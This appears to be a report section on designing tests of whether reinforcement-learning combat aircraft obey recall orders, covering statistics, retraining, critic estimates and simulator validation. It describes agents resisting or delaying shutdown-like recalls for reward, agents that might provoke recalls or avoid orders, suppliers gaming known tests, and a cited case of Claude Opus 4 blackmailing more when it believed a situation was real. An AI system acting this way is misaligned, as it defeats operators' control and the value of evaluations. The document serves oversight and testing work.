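Testers can next issue orders that the agent can obey with almost no loss of reward, such as a recall after the last enemy has fled. An aircraft that ignores these too probably never learned what the order means. One that obeys them but ignores a recall just before a kill may be doing so to collect the reward for the kill, although a policy trained with recalls only at quiet moments could behave the same way. Retraining can distinguish between these explanations.

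Physical limits require a standard of comparison. A slow or damaged aircraft may need several seconds to turn, however willing its software. From the same starting state, testers can fly a hand-written routine, or a controller optimised only to obey quickly and safely, and calculate:

avoidable delay = the policy's delay − the reference controller's delay

If the policy takes nine seconds to stop after an order and the reference controller takes two, seven seconds were avoidable. If both take nine, the engineers should look for the cause of the delay in the airframe, the safety filter or the specification.

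Unless the recall means "leave now", some delay may be justified when an immediate exit would expose the aircraft's tail. The specification should identify these cases by a rule based on range and angle, and the testers should apply the rule before they see how the policy behaves. They can check the rule with a third copy of the fight, in which hand-written software forces the aircraft to leave at once. If the aircraft survives as often in that copy, the delay did not make it safer and the specification should not allow it.

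A few forged orders belong in the programme as well, because an aircraft that obeys everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### How many trials are enough

If an aircraft obeys in every one of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no failures in 30 trials, which might be all that a flight programme can afford, the bound is 9.5 per cent. It falls to about 1 per cent after 300 trials without a failure and to 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

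A requirement of no failures in 300 trials would reject many good aircraft. An aircraft with a true failure rate of one in 200 recalls, half the rate allowed by a 99 per cent specification, would pass only about 22 per cent of the time. Larger tests can allow some failures and still give the buyer the same protection.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that an aircraft failing 0.5% of the time passes |
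|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |

In each row, an aircraft that fails at least 1 per cent of the time has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Applying the bottom row to all eight combinations of order and danger would take 24,000 pairs, or 48,000 runs. If each run lasts a minute, that is 800 hours of simulated flight. Lockheed used far more runs, billions of simulated missions, to train its missile-evasion agents.

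Testers will also want to compare conditions. Suppose an aircraft obeys 98 per cent of recalls when the way home is clear and 90 per cent when an enemy is close behind. The number of trials needed in each condition is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.90)² ≈ 135

The values in the first bracket are chosen so that a difference this large would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in four tests out of five. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

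All of these figures assume that the trials are independent. In a simulator with no randomness, running the same fight 300 times gives the same result every time, so it counts as one trial. Ten recalls issued in successive seconds of one fight add little more information than one. The tester should run many different fights and issue one recall in each, at a randomly chosen moment.

The results also apply only to situations like those in the sample. The Department of Defense warns that average performance is often a poor guide to how machine-learning systems behave, because a small change in the input can produce a very different output. Standard test designs rely on behaviour changing smoothly between tested points, so they can miss failures in between. Sampling also cannot establish very low failure rates. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional methods might need hundreds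 of billions of hours of testing to assure the safety of an autonomous control system. For rates that low, a buyer would have to rely on an independent override such as run-time assurance.

### Retraining with a different loss penalty

A paired simulation can show that an aircraft leaves late. To test whether the survival term is the cause, the developer has to train copies that differ only in that term. One group might have no loss penalty, another the supplier's penalty, and a third twice that penalty. Each copy should start from a fresh network, because a finished agent may keep habits it learned under the original reward.

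The number of separately trained networks matters more than the number of trials per network, because training can produce different models from the same inputs, as the Department of Defense notes in its manual. Suppose a tester trains one network with a penalty and one without, recalls each 135 times, and finds a clear difference. The penalty may not be the cause, since two networks trained with identical rewards might have differed just as much. Each training run, rather than each recall, therefore counts as one observation.

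The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary between runs. If the average delay typically differs by about one second between runs with the same reward, detecting a 1.5-second effect of the penalty takes about eight runs per group. Testing three penalty sizes would then take about 24 runs.

Suppliers may object to the cost. Shorter training runs would reduce it, but they could miss a problem that appears only late in training, as it did with the StarCraft units that prolonged their battles. Another way to save money is to drop the middle group and compare only zero and double the penalty, where any effect should be largest. With a very high penalty, however, the agents may never learn to fight, as happened to several algorithms in the StarCraft experiments of Gupta and colleagues. Testing whether an aircraft that avoids combat accepts a recall order would reveal little about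 whether one that seeks combat would accept it.

The copies will also get into different situations. Agents with a large loss penalty may keep further from the enemy, so their recalls are easier to obey. Testers can isolate the penalty's effect on the response to an order by recalling every copy from the same set of starting states. They can then measure how often each copy gets into dangerous positions on its own, which shows how the penalty affects the danger of obeying a recall.

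If the survival penalty causes the delay, the delay should grow with the penalty when leaving is dangerous and waiting makes it safer, but stay the same or shrink when the way home is clear. If the delay grew equally in both cases, that would suggest another cause, such as poorer flying by the copies with the larger penalty. If copies with no survival penalty were just as slow, testers could next vary the reward for kills and any penalty for distance from the enemy.

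### Reading the agent's own estimates

Many training algorithms learn a second network, often called a critic, that estimates the return from each situation or action. If the policy has an input for stop orders and the critic shares it, a tester can switch the order on and off while leaving everything else unchanged. Two differences are worth calculating:

gain from avoiding the order = V(state, no order) − V(state, order)

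gain from disobeying it = Q(state, order, fight on) − Q(state, order, turn for home)

As before, V is the estimate for a situation and Q the estimate for an action taken in it. The two differences can have opposite signs, because an agent may lose a great deal when an order arrives and still do best by obeying it. Such an agent would pass a test of obedience but would have a reason to fly where orders cannot reach it. A negative first difference is also a warning, because it means the agent gains from being recalled and may learn to provoke a recall. In the earlier example, where the agent earned 6 points for obeying and 5.025 for continuing, both differences are about −1, so the agent would gain both by obeying and by getting itself recalled.

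The Department of Defense recommends a broader version of this idea, which it calls cognitive instrumentation. Engineers build recording tools into an autonomous system to capture what it perceives and how it reaches decisions, so that testers can tell a faulty sensor from an inadequate algorithm or too little training data. The department acknowledges that resources for this are still lacking and that AI components may need further methods to explain them.

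A critic's estimates can be badly wrong, especially in situations that were rare in training, and they did not predict what the agent did in the coin game of Langosco and colleagues. Testers with access to the reward function can check the critic by running the simulator many times from the same state, with the policy free to choose in one set of runs and forced by a routine to obey in the other, and comparing the average returns. Where the critic's estimates match the simulation results, using them to choose which states to test in a full trial takes little compute. Testers should not use them to decide whether an aircraft passes.

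### Searching for the worst recall

Random sampling will rarely produce an unusual combination of conditions, such as a recall that arrives when the agent has one missile left, the enemy is one hit from destruction and the radio is fading. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations. It recommends software that searches the simulator for conditions where behaviour changes abruptly or approaches a limit, and it lists several existing tools that do this.

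For stop orders, the search should maximise avoidable delay rather than total delay, because a search for total delay would soon find aircraft that were physically unable to turn. It would start with a few thousand random states, keep those with the longest avoidable delays, alter them slightly and repeat. It should be able to alter the order's timing as well as positions, speeds, weapons and radio conditions. A second search could look for states in which the aircraft obeys at once and is shot down because of how it turned.

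The search can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because it selects for failures. To find out how much a bad state matters, testers can sample 300 states close to it. If the aircraft fails in 200 of them, a pilot would recognise the situation and the commander could learn to avoid it. If it fails in only one, the problem is more likely brittleness, the Department of Defense's term for sensitivity to small changes. Brittleness is harder to repair and harder to warn operators about.

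Suppliers should not see all the test states in advance. For the systems its manual covers, the Department of Defense requires an independent set of test data that testers withhold from the developer. Withholding some fights and recall times in the same way would stop a supplier from passing by training its policy only on the known ones.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

Simulators leave things out and can easily get delays wrong. The Department of Defense warns that errors in the timing of sensor readings and model outputs can make simulated behaviour inaccurate. It advises running the system's actual software on the processors it will use in service, because other setups may miss important failures. If the simulator delivered each order to the policy instantly but the real radio took two seconds, an aircraft with a five-second deadline could pass in simulation and fail in the air.

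Flight tests are too few to measure obedience precisely, so they are mainly useful for checking the simulator. The Department of Defense recommends running large batches of simulations that need few resources to find the informative cases, then repeating a few of those cases under more accurate conditions. If the results disagree, the simulation's models or assumptions are usually wrong, and testers should correct them and run the batch again.

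Suppose testers issue 30 recalls in flight, half from ordinary situations and half from the worst the search found. If all 30 succeed, the result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent in such a mixture. The delays are more informative, because if the difference between the real and simulated delay varies by about one second from trial to trial, testers could use the 30 recalls to estimate the simulator's average error in delay to within about 0.4 seconds.

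The X-62A's flights against simulated missiles show how to make dangerous cases safer to test. All three participants interviewed by Aerospace America agreed that their method had carried the agents' skills from simulation to flight. Two expect the method to contribute to DARPA's AIR programme. Adding a recall order halfway through an evasion would be a modest extension of such flights. Testers would have to keep self-destruction in the simulator, except for a ground check that the command reaches a disarmed device.

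A hazard analysis before a flight test is worth doing even when an aircraft has already passed its safety reviews. The Department of Defense describes a team that did one for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory reviews were complete. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the switch to human control safe might itself have been unsafe.

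### Retesting after an update

The Department of Defense notes that a model's performance changes whenever developers retrain it on new data, and that the size of the change is generally unpredictable. Testers therefore cannot assume that results for the old version hold for the new one. This is a serious objection to expensive one-off tests, but less so to automated simulations, which testers can repeat for each update.

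Testing the old and new versions from the same starting states makes small changes in obedience easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 3,000 states, 15 that the old version handled correctly now produce failures and three former failures are now correct. Obedience has fallen by only 0.4 percentage points, but a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the update had made no real difference. Testers should then add new secret states, since the supplier may have learned the old ones, and repeat flights only where the new version behaves differently.

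The aircraft also needs monitoring in service. The National Academies advise adding instruments to fielded AI systems to track their performance, and the Department of Defense wants each programme to set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs further tests. Logging the timing of every recall would provide evidence from real missions at little cost. The department's manual also calls for test organisations to support a return to an earlier version if problems appear, which helps only if that version passed the same trials.

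If a language model assigns the aircraft's tasks, it may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *SurvAIval* cites a 2025 experiment in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the samples where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. Unannounced recalls during routine training sorties would give the aircraft's language model fewer clues that it was being tested.
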